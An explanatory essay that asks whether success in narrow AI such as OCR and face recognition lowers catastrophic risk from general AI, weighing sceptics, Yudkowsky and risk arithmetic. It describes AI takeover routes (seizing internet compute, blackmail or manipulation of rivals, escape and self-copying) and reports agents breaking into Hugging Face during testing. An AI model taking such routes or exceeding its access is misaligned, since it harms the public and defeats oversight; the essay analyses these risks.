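# Do practical successes in narrow AI reduce the risk from general AI?

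## Narrow AI, general AI and the argument that practical work is safer

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems built so far do one useful job each. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns pictures of printed or handwritten text into text that a computer can search and edit. Face recognition checks whether two photographs show the same person, or identifies a person caught on camera. The engineers who built such systems rarely aimed to do more than make them work.

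Some people reason that if most AI research aims at practical tools, such as scanners and cameras, then most of it is harmless and the field is unlikely to produce a dangerous general AI. Others reply that the outcome may not depend on what most researchers do, because one small group could carelessly build general AI while everyone else works on narrow tools. Whether narrow successes lower the risk from general AI depends partly on technical questions and partly on money, incentives and the conduct of a few organisations.

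### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and AGI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines narrow AI as AI designed for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks". Its examples are ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess.

OCR fits the definition closely. It takes in an image, which a computer represents as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and outputs a string of characters. A face recognition system takes in a photograph and, in the usual modern design, converts the face into a list of a few hundred numbers. Its builders have trained it to produce similar lists only when two pictures show the same person. The system then measures how far apart two lists are and outputs "match" or "no match", or it searches a stored collection for the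 nearest list and outputs the name attached to it.

Neither system can do anything else. An OCR program can return the words of a contract, but it cannot take in a question about the contract or answer one. Developers trained it only to make fewer mistakes on characters, just as they trained the other system only to make fewer mistakes on faces. A better OCR program misreads fewer letters but gains no other abilities.

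General-purpose AI can do many distinct tasks. The best-known examples are large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and can translate, summarise, answer questions and write computer code. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stronger notion. It means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same review, warns against confusing the two. It notes that AGI has no universal definition, while several existing systems count as general-purpose.

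The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is less clear than the examples suggest. Under the 2025 edition's rule, a general-purpose model remains general-purpose even after someone adapts it mainly to a narrower job. An OCR service that runs on a large language model therefore uses general-purpose AI, although customers only see it convert pages to text. This means that anyone who counts "narrow" projects by looking at products will count too many. Bengio and colleagues also classify AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose, because scientists can adapt models of that kind to a variety of other problems.

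In this debate, risk from general AI means catastrophic harm from either misalignment or misuse. Misalignment is a system's tendency to act against what people intend or value. In the worst case, general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Misuse means people deliberately using a capable system to cause harm, for instance to help make a biological weapon. Narrow AI has also caused harm, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations. Those harms matter, but they are separate from the catastrophic risk discussed here. Someone can think face recognition threatens privacy and still ask whether building it makes a catastrophe from general AI less likely.

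### The claim as its holders put it

The best-known published versions of the claim date from 2015 to 2017. At that time, systems built with deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) had begun to outperform people at particular tasks, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were publicly warning about what AI might do to humanity. Nobody had yet built anything like today's language models, and some of the people who made the claim may well think differently now.

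The most official statement came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that convenes a panel every five years to assess the field. In its 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, seventeen experts "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Their reason was that none of the approaches they considered amounted to a "general purpose" AI. Existing systems were "specialized to accomplish particular tasks", and each application took years of focused research and its own careful construction. Nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own, and the panel thought it unlikely that anyone would in the near future. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018), the project's retrospective, likewise describes specialised technologies as already part of daily life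 and generalised intelligence as "much further from realization".

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), Alan Bundy, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, offered a theory to explain the same observation. He thought the alarm rested on a false picture of intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, that AI was steadily climbing. He pictured intelligence instead as a space of many dimensions, in which AI systems sit at points unlike any animal, with expertise "very high in very narrow areas, but non-existent elsewhere". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not move the pieces on a board. The self-driving car that won a Pentagon-sponsored race in 2007 could only drive. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but could not play chess or drive, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol 4–1, could only play Go. When companies applied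 the same techniques in new fields, each new product was also narrow.

In *AI Dangers*, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) doubted that the techniques behind narrow AI would broaden out soon, if at all. They argued that almost all the recent advances had come from supervised learning, which requires people to label every training example with the right answer, and that most of the world's data is unlabelled. The successes were all in "narrow specialized tasks such as image recognition", and none of the algorithms repeatedly improved itself, as scenarios of runaway intelligence require. Dubhashi and Lappin admitted that nobody could calculate a meaningful probability of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. They still judged the probability "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and added that most leading researchers agreed.

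A second part of the claim is that AI researchers are mostly not trying to build general intelligence. Work in AI, Dubhashi and Lappin wrote, "generally seeks to solve particular tasks, rather than to model general human intelligence". Motherboard's *It's Way Too Early to Be Afraid of a Superintelligent AI*, by a graduate researcher in late 2015, is blunter: "Nobody's even trying." The researcher argued that narrow and general AI were "fundamentally different avenues of research", and that few people had any reason to attempt the harder problem because narrow AI had done so well and still had so much easy work left.

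These writers also did not expect the aim to change. Bundy compared AI with flight, as did Dubhashi and Lappin. Engineers build jets and helicopters rather than machines with flapping wings, because a closer copy of a bird would cost more and carry passengers no better. Bundy foresaw a "zoo" of diverse machines, each as intelligent as its task required. He did not think AGI impossible in principle, but he wrote that he had lived through too many waves of hype to expect the latest one to deliver what the earlier ones had not.

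Bundy thought the danger came from machines that were "too dumb". People who see a program win at Go assume that it must be clever in other ways, and then trust such systems with tasks beyond their abilities. A diagnostic program may be given a case of a disease it cannot diagnose, or a self-driving car may end up in a situation its designers never anticipated. Such failures threaten individuals but not humanity as a whole, though Bundy took one exception seriously. The Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile-defence system proposed in 1983, would have had only seconds to detect a Soviet launch and destroy the missiles, too little time for a person to intervene. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack. Narrow software with control over nuclear weapons could do catastrophic harm, so even the claim's defenders did not think narrow AI was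 always harmless.

### What the claim assumes

The counterargument is that if the outcome depends mainly on whichever project first passes some threshold of capability, a thousand harmless laboratories do not offset one that pursues general intelligence without regard for safety. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has made this argument in terms of single defectors. The graduate researcher in Motherboard had partly anticipated it, saying that "tiny pockets" of people said they were building general AI, but that the job would take thousands of researchers decades and neither a rogue genius nor a few start-up employees would manage it. The two sides therefore disagree about what a small group can do and whether the aims of the majority affect the result at all.

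Another gap in the claim is that a harmless project adds nothing to the risk but doesn't necessarily reduce it. To reduce it, narrow work has to slow general AI projects, remove the reason for them, or make them more careful. The published statements combine several inferences, and each needs its own assumption.

- Most AI projects are harmless, so the field is. The 2016 panel reasoned roughly like this. The inference works if the danger of a field behaves like an average over its projects, and fails if the worst project sets it.
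- Narrow work diverts people and money from general AI. This is the Motherboard argument about easy work. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, attribute a similar view to Erik Larson, who holds that practical applications have displaced the hard work that AGI would need. It requires that narrow and general projects compete for the same resources, and that narrow projects do not supply the general ones with methods, hardware or customers.
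- Specialised tools make general ones unnecessary. Bundy expected automation to arrive as a coalition of systems, each doing one narrowly defined task, with people directing the coalition and handling the odd cases. That requires buyers to go on preferring many specialised tools to one general one.
- Narrow work teaches safety. Bundy wanted AI systems to carry a model of their own limits, warn users when they strayed past them and explain their reasoning, and he wanted better methods for verifying them. The 2016 panel feared that public suspicion would drive AI development "underground" and impede safety work. Here the assumption is that lessons from limited systems carry over to far more capable ones.

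Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. For example, engineers might learn a lot about reliability from narrow projects, but those projects might also bring general AI sooner.

### Whether narrow progress shows that AGI is remote

All four rest on an older inference, that a general machine must be a long way off because decades of work have produced one specialised success after another and no general machine. Bundy asked what reason there was to expect faster progress than the field had made since John McCarthy advocated general machine intelligence at its founding conference in 1956. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who sat on the 2016 panel, traced the worry about AI to "a fundamental error", as Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote him, in which people mistook real advances in one aspect of AI for progress on the enormous problem of building a mind with a will of its own.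 On this inference, the record of narrow work is evidence that the risk was small to begin with, whereas on the other four, narrow work reduces the risk.

The argument was always weak when it relied on the slow pace of past progress. Dubhashi and Lappin themselves observed that progress in AI comes in irregular and often unanticipated spurts. They were objecting to people who drew exponential curves, but the point applies equally to anyone who assumes slow progress will continue. The better version of the argument was based on reasons why narrow techniques would stay narrow that were specific enough to test.

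They have fared badly. The 2016 panel said that every application needed its own construction; developers of general-purpose models now train one model on billions or trillions of examples, and it then performs tasks for which nobody built a separate system. Labels turned out to be much less of an obstacle than Dubhashi and Lappin supposed, because a model can learn by predicting the next word of ordinary text, where the text itself supplies the right answer. They had also quoted three pioneers of deep learning, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, to the effect that major progress would come from "systems that combine representation learning with complex reasoning". Systems that fit the description arrived within a decade. By 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report, models that work through intermediate steps before answering had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems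 at the level of a human gold medallist. (The Bengio who chairs that review is the same one.)

The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that models outperform the human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, and that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, have risen from 60 to nearly 100 percent. Those figures are from spring 2026, and the models of late 2026 are stronger.

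The Stanford study has moved a long way from its first report. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, announced its third report on 10 November, and a summary line in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance". But according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the third report's panel thinks that scaling, or making models better by making them bigger, is hitting limits, and that AI "is not yet paying its way". Both points concern future growth and profit. A slowdown would not remove the general-purpose systems that now exist, which the first panel looked for in 2016 and did not find.

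Part of the sceptics' case still holds. General-purpose AI is still weaker than AGI, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues called its abilities "jagged" because systems that answered expert questions had trouble counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic mistakes in long pieces of work. These uneven abilities look more like Bundy's many-dimensional space than a ladder, and they fit his forecast that the areas of dumbness would shrink without disappearing. It is also unclear how far off AGI is, and the same review's scenarios for 2030 range from stagnation to a sharp acceleration.

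An AI system with uneven abilities can still be dangerous in the areas where it is strong. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. That concern arose without AGI, so much of the misuse risk would now remain even if sceptics are right that AGI is remote.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also reply that if general AI is far away, methods for making it safe may be further away still. Their survey is partisan, since it classifies sceptics by their supposed mistakes, but this point is fair and does not depend on when general AI arrives. The Motherboard article cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared work on AI risk to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a rejoinder that people are already spending heavily on the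 journey, and that a better comparison is planning to move to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe. Michael Littman, another computer scientist in their survey, made the strongest objection to starting early when he said in 2015 that nobody could usefully design airbags before having the idea of a car. That was reasonable then, but safety researchers now have general-purpose systems on which to run their experiments.

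## Whether many harmless projects lower the total risk

One AI project is enough to cause a catastrophe, so averaging the danger over all projects doesn't measure the total risk. If a town has a thousand bookshops and five fireworks factories, opening another thousand bookshops makes the average business safer but doesn't change the chance of an explosion.

### How the risks of separate projects combine

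Suppose project i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe, and the projects are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another. The chance that every project turns out safely is then the product of the separate chances, and the total risk is what remains:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

A project that cannot cause a catastrophe has p = 0, so it contributes a factor of 1 to the product. Adding harmless projects therefore does not change the total risk, however many there are.

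The table below applies the formula to 1,000 narrow projects with no risk and five AGI projects with a 2 percent risk each. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Situation | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 narrow projects, five AGI projects at 2% | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6% |
| 2,000 narrow projects, the same five AGI projects | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6% |
| Narrow work draws off two of the AGI projects | 1 − 0.98³ | 5.9% |
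| Methods from narrow work raise the risk of all five to 4% | 1 − 0.96⁵ | 18.5% |
| Both effects together | 1 − 0.96³ | 11.5% |

Doubling the number of narrow projects roughly halves the average risk per project, from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, but the total stays at 9.6 percent. Narrow work changes the total only when it changes the number of AGI projects or the risk from each one. Those two effects can easily cancel. If narrow work diverts two of the five AGI projects but its methods raise the risk from each of the other three from 2 percent to about 3.3 percent, the total is still about 9.6 percent.

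Assigning zero risk to every narrow project is questionable. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that every level of AI power has its own characteristic catastrophes, and even Bundy made an exception for software in control of nuclear weapons. If each of the 1,000 narrow projects carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, together they would add about as much risk as the five AGI projects, bringing the total to 18.2 percent. Zero is a fair figure for most narrow work, since it is hard to see how an OCR program, for example, could cause a global catastrophe. But adding more narrow projects does increase the total risk if those projects carry any risk of their own.

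### When the projects are not independent

Real AGI projects resemble one another, so their failures may not be independent. If all five relied on the same safety technique, they might all fail together because of a hidden flaw in it, or not at all. The total risk would then be 2 percent instead of 9.6. If no two projects could fail together, it would be 10 percent. The total always lies between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks, and assuming independence puts it near the top of that range.

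An intermediate case is probably more realistic. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that making AGI safe is much harder than developers think, and that each project has a 20 percent chance of disaster if so and no chance otherwise. Each project still has a 2 percent risk overall, but the total risk is 6.7 percent. A near miss at one company would then be evidence that all the other projects are dangerous too.

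One project can also change how risky another is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that current cybersecurity cannot stop states from stealing developers' models, so a careful company's work may end up being used by people who take fewer precautions. Competition may also lead teams to neglect safety. But a project that built a safe and powerful AI might be able to protect people from other projects' AI.

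### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Whether a careful majority can protect everyone from a careless minority depends on what a single AI can do. Yudkowsky considered the possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), where he sorted proposals for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate.

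A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a specific task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the countries of the United Nations, to act in a particular way. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. Yudkowsky thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing world politics. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed if their supporters have decades to work. He called unanimous strategies unworkable, though people still propose them.

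He then asked which kind of strategy AI would require. By "Friendly AI" he meant, roughly, general AI that does not choose to harm humanity. He described four situations, each resting on a pair of assumptions:

- A majority of friendly AIs is enough. The first powerful general AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Yudkowsky compared this to the world before nuclear and biological weapons, when defectors could do harm but not on a global scale. Laws that made researchers report their safety strategies could help here without preventing every mistake.
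- One friendly AI is enough. Again the first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and a single friendly AI, working with human institutions, can fend off any number of unfriendly ones. This might hold if institutions could reliably tell the two apart and give the friendly ones power that people could take back.
- The first AI decides the outcome. The first AI past some key threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly. If it is friendly, it can keep hostile AIs from arising or from doing harm, or find some other way to secure humanity's future.
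- Every AI has to be friendly. A single AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of friendly AIs to protect it, and no AI can stop researchers from building one AI after another.

The last situation calls for a unanimous strategy, and Yudkowsky compared it to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. If each project carries a 2 percent risk, the formula gives a total risk that passes 50 percent at the 35th project and reaches 99 percent at the 228th. Yudkowsky thought this combination of assumptions unlikely.

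The same five projects can be nearly harmless or extremely dangerous, depending on which situation holds. Suppose five groups all build AGI. Four are careful, and each has a 5 percent chance of building an unfriendly AI. The fifth is careless and has a 50 percent chance. These chances are independent. For the third situation, suppose also that each group is equally likely to finish first.

| Situation | Catastrophe happens if | Risk |
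|---|---|---|
| One friendly AI is enough | all five are unfriendly | 0.0003% |
| A majority is enough | at least three are unfriendly | 0.7% |
| The first AI decides | the first is unfriendly | 14% |
| Every AI has to be friendly | any one is unfriendly | 59% |

Adding a thousand OCR companies changes none of these figures, even where a majority is enough, because the majority must be AIs that can defend people against other AIs. Yudkowsky made the same point about AIs whose builders cap their abilities. If capped AIs can neither defeat uncapped ones nor prevent anyone from building them, they "cancel out of the equation". Narrow systems are capped by design, so the point applies to them too, unless they help to stop a dangerous system.

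Adding safe projects does lower the total risk if they are careful AGI projects and the first AI decides the outcome. Five more careful groups would lower the risk from 14 to 9.5 percent, because the careless group would be less likely to finish first. (If every AI has to be friendly, the same five groups would raise the risk from 59 to 68 percent.) This matters for the claim that narrow work diverts people from AGI, because such a diversion could raise the risk. If two of the four careful groups switched to narrow work and the careless one did not, the 14 percent would rise to 20.

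### The first-mover effect

Yudkowsky called the third situation a first-mover effect. Businesses use a similar term for the advantage of entering a market early, when a company may secure scarce resources before its rivals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that this commercial advantage does not always exist, since companies that arrive later often do better. That is weak evidence about Yudkowsky's version, in which latecomers may never get the chance to compete.

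He described three thresholds that could produce the effect. An AI might become good enough at improving its own design to reach superintelligence within weeks, before any rival gets close. Two AIs might be only days apart, but the leader gains a fast way to act on the physical world, such as molecular nanotechnology, six hours before the other and uses it to disable the rival project. Or an AI might be the first to take over the internet's computing power, deny it to the others, and then hold them back through economic pressure, blackmail or manipulation. The second case implies that one project could win decisively even in a close race.

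Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a sudden jump was an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added material slowly and steadily, and the reaction sustained itself once each fission caused, on average, more than one new fission. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement might work similarly. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one initial improvement produces about 1,667 in total before the process dies out. At 1.0006, the process can keep growing until something else stops it. A small advance in research could therefore move an AI from just below 1 to just above it.

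He also pointed to human evolution, in which brains grew gradually under steady selection, yet humans went from living in caves to building skyscrapers while chimpanzees, their close relatives, did not. An AI that reached some level of competence might also suddenly acquire far more hardware.

These analogies show that a threshold is possible but not that AI has one. Yudkowsky judged sharp jumps likely but admitted that he could not calculate their probability precisely. One of his examples, which now looks weaker, was an AI that solved protein folding, ordered custom DNA by email and had the beginnings of nanotechnology within about a week. AlphaFold now predicts protein structures on a huge scale and has not given anyone control of the world, although designing proteins that work together as machinery is much harder than predicting their shapes.

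He argued more convincingly that a safety plan that relies on slow progress may fail disastrously if progress is sudden. An AI built to stay friendly through a sudden jump should also stay friendly without one, just as a bridge built for trucks can carry cars. This is a good reason to prepare for a first mover even if one is unlikely.

Some governments and strategists now take a similar idea for granted. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Strategists speak of a "decisive strategic advantage", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes as a lead that its holder can keep indefinitely or even increase. The paper cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI improves itself rapidly.

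Others doubt that any project would get so far ahead. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that there may be no fixed level of ability at which an AI becomes dominant, that rapid growth may give way to diminishing returns, and that a leader has to stay ahead long enough to use its lead. *Against racing to AGI* adds that an AI that could overpower today's systems may not be able to overpower a rival only slightly behind it. Rivals can also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

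These are good arguments against racing for supremacy, but they are less reassuring about safety, because they mostly cast doubt on whether the first AI could hold back the rest. If it cannot, and a single AI can still cause a catastrophe, then every AI has to be friendly, and the risk in the example is 59 percent instead of 14. Showing that a careless project cannot decide the outcome therefore requires showing that it cannot do catastrophic harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that advanced AI will probably have goals of its own, so the country that wins such a race may not be in control.

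### Whether trade would hold a single project back

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall gave reasons to doubt that one AI could race ahead alone. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) noted that researchers had tried for half a century to build systems that improve themselves indefinitely, and had consistently failed. As Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) explain in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, he also argued on economic grounds that an AI would do better to specialise in what it does well and trade for everything else, as people and companies do, than to work only on itself.

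The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* attributes the relevant technical progress to 30,000 people. Each person contributes very little, so a single human-level AI working on itself would improve at a rate that is "essentially flat". It would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware each year. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, finds this one of the more convincing arguments against a sudden takeover, since a lone AI would have to outpace a world economy of seven billion people. People who want power usually go to Wall Street or Silicon Valley rather than plotting alone to take over the world.

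If Hall is right, an AI's progress depends on the economy around it, so narrow projects matter a little because they help make that economy productive. But *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that this holds only while trade is the faster way for the AI to improve. In the Foresight Institute's own calculation, the AI stops trading once it can match the pace of hardware progress by itself.

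That point may come sooner than the accountant example suggests, because software can be copied. A developer that can run 30,000 human-level copies has as many workers as the entire workforce in the calculation. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman imagines the world going from millions of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs to the equivalent of billions or trillions. Chips and electricity would limit the number of copies, but a company with large data centres could still do far more work than one accountant.

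Trade may not protect people even if Hall is right about a single AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that AGIs could trade among themselves, improve together and leave humans behind. Tomasik notes that selling software that many people want to install would also be a good way for an AI to spread. A human-level AI with copies all over the internet might then take control of important infrastructure without rapidly improving itself.

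### Whether slow adoption limits the damage

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025). They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. An AI gains power when people build it into products, connect it to important systems and let it make decisions, all of which takes time.

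Electricity took about forty years to show up in productivity statistics because factories had to reorganise around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand good results on minor tasks before trusting an AI with important ones, so a system that misinterpreted its instructions badly enough to be dangerous would normally fail early. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show that its true probability is zero.

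On this view, a careless project could build a very capable AI and still not decide the outcome, because the AI would have to overcome the rest of society to gain the power to do catastrophic harm. This directly challenges Yudkowsky's first assumption, so it answers him better than doubts about who would win a race.

The authors have since given more weight to rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote in their tests. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI has its effects. They think both AI executives and some of the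 industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every such limit.

Twelve days later, Williams (2026) responded in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many well-informed people, some with impressive forecasting records, expect AI to automate AI research within a few years and transform the world soon afterwards. Williams argues that it would be wrong to dismiss them. Their views are a reason to take the forecast seriously, but they are not evidence that the obstacles will disappear.

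Sotala and Yampolskiy give a more specific reason for caution, that an obstacle can disappear suddenly. Automating half the work of developing AI can at most double the speed of development, but automating 99 percent of it can make development roughly a hundred times as fast. Progress could therefore look manageable until the last few human tasks are automated. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that such rapid progress would force decisions much faster than human institutions are built to make them. Slow institutions might delay the adoption of AI, but they might also be slow to defend against it.

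The larger weakness is that evidence about slow adoption mostly describes ordinary organisations. Hospitals and banks may wait years before trusting a new system, but a reckless developer can give its AI access to its own computers on the first day. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Sinha lists the incident among the triggers for that September's alarm about AI safety. It was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that an AI can harm outsiders before anyone adopts it.

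Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that an AI might escape from a relatively obscure operator and copy itself, and they left military AI out of their analysis. To defend against an escaped AI, they propose strengthening the systems it would have to attack, through better cybersecurity and protection for critical infrastructure. Kapoor and colleagues now call such resilience the most neglected defence, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In the original example, defences that halved the risk from each of the five AGI projects would cut the total from 9.6 percent to 4.9 percent, even if nobody knew in advance which project was the careless one.

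## Whether narrow successes draw people and money away from general AI

Narrow AI work can lower the total risk if it reduces the number of AGI projects, most directly by taking people and money those projects would have used. For example, an engineer who spends ten years improving face recognition does not spend those years on general intelligence.

Practical applications have an advantage over general AI in attracting people and money. According to lecture slides from the University of Central Florida, specialised AI has dominated the field because researchers want to solve specific problems, agencies fund research on them, and companies want specific products. Progress on such problems is also easy to measure. An OCR team can report that its program misreads 2 percent of characters this year, down from 3 percent last year, while a general intelligence project may have nothing comparable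 to report for decades. Hayes-Roth (1997), in *Artificial Intelligence*, held that a field should be able to show incremental progress, and thought that many researchers and funders agreed.

Nils Nilsson, one of the early AI researchers, met this preference when he proposed work on general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s. In a history of the field, Nilsson (2010) recalls that potential sponsors would ask, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" The reply that it was supposed to be general purpose seldom satisfied people who had specific problems to solve.

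But diversion only works if the supply of people and money is more or less fixed, and a successful application can enlarge the whole field. Suppose AI has 100 researchers, 10 of whom work on general intelligence. If a commercial success triples the field and halves the share working on general intelligence to 5 percent, general AI grows from 10 researchers to 15. It would lose researchers only if its share fell below 3.3 percent. So a falling share does not prove that narrow work has slowed general AI, and the absolute numbers matter more.

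### The turn to applications

The founders of AI wanted general intelligence. In his proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, John McCarthy conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon called one of their early programs the General Problem Solver. But Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described a major later shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which were highly competent but only in a particular area of expertise.

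The best-known performance programs were expert systems, which applied rules obtained from human specialists. Their early successes in the 1980s filled AI conferences and led to a boom in startups, which collapsed when the products failed to meet expectations. The damage to AI's reputation affected everyone in the field. Expert systems thus disappointed people too, which complicates the usual story that researchers retreated to safe, practical work after general AI had disappointed them.

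According to a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), over-promising led to several "winters", and other computer scientists often viewed the field with scepticism. Before deep learning took off, even many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and preferred to stress the statistical rigour of their work. AI researchers learned to leave speculation about the future to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom.

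By the 2000s, most of the projects Nilsson found in AI laboratories were what he called "niche" systems, for jobs such as animating films, analysing genomes and assisting surgeons. People who wanted broader systems presented their work as a departure from normal practice. At Stanford, Andrew Ng's team was building a household robot that could unload a dishwasher and pick up objects it had never seen before, and described this as a break with thirty years of work on "fragmented AI subfields". DARPA, the American military research agency, had a programme for an office assistant that could learn and reason, which it called the first broad effort of its kind since the 1980s.

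People who openly pursued AGI organised separately. The Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, chaired by Ben Goertzel, ran its own conferences and workshops. It used the word "general" to distinguish its subject from mainstream AI, which it said focused on systems with very specialised abilities.

In 2015, some of the most influential corporate researchers still gave little weight to AGI. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) reports on a debate that December at a leading machine learning conference. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, and Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, did not want to spend time on the possibility of AGI because they considered it too distant. LeCun said he did not know what "human-level intelligence" meant. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, disagreed and argued for preparing early.

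Nilsson had been trying to reverse the trend for years. *Eye on the Prize* predicted a return to general programs, which would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. A decade later, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nilsson argued that AI worthy of the name could do most of the work people do for pay, and that researchers should build a system that could learn any job instead of automating jobs one at a time. He proposed an "employment test" to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could perform acceptably.

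All this shows that researchers neglected general AI for a long time, but it is harder to show that narrow successes were the reason. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to the field during its first sixty years, and that their failure to achieve it shows only that the goal is very hard. If people avoided general AI because it was hard, they might have gone into statistics or chip design had OCR and expert systems not existed. Nilsson's recollection of his sponsors is better evidence that narrow projects drew money away, because he wanted to build a general-purpose robot and they wanted to pay for something else. But this is only one researcher's recollection, and the sponsors might have spent the money outside AI if no narrow projects had been available.

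Some researchers working on narrow tasks may still be pursuing general AI. Baum (2016) noted that much AI work at the time was on tasks such as image and speech recognition, but thought that this research was ultimately about improving AI capabilities for their own sake. Counting every image-recognition paper as effort lost to general AI would therefore overestimate the diversion.

The diversion that did occur probably delayed general AI somewhat. A delay reduces risk mainly if people use the time to prepare, and the disrepute that discouraged work on AGI also discouraged academic researchers from studying its dangers. However, some of the people who kept working on AGI were openly concerned about safety, so the stigma did not leave only careless people in the field. Nilsson records that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Goertzel was director of research, described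 advanced AI as both an opportunity and a risk.

### How the money returned to general AI

The best argument that narrow AI reduces risk by drawing people and money away from general AI came from philosophers and historians of science who objected to comparing AI with the atomic bomb. In about 2019, Martin and Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that businesses were developing AI for profit and had its experts working on many different goals, whereas the Manhattan Project had gathered the leading physicists in one country to work on a single goal. They thought AI was more like the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal and became part of many other systems.

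Martin and Halina also compared budgets. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in today's money. In peacetime, even much smaller sums are hard to get for a single scientific project. Congress cancelled a particle accelerator in 1993 after its expected cost had reached $12 billion. Governments' new AI strategies had at most about $2 billion each and covered a wide range of technologies. Martin and Halina thought the world might spend as much on AI as the United States had spent on the bomb, but only over several decades and not on any one project.

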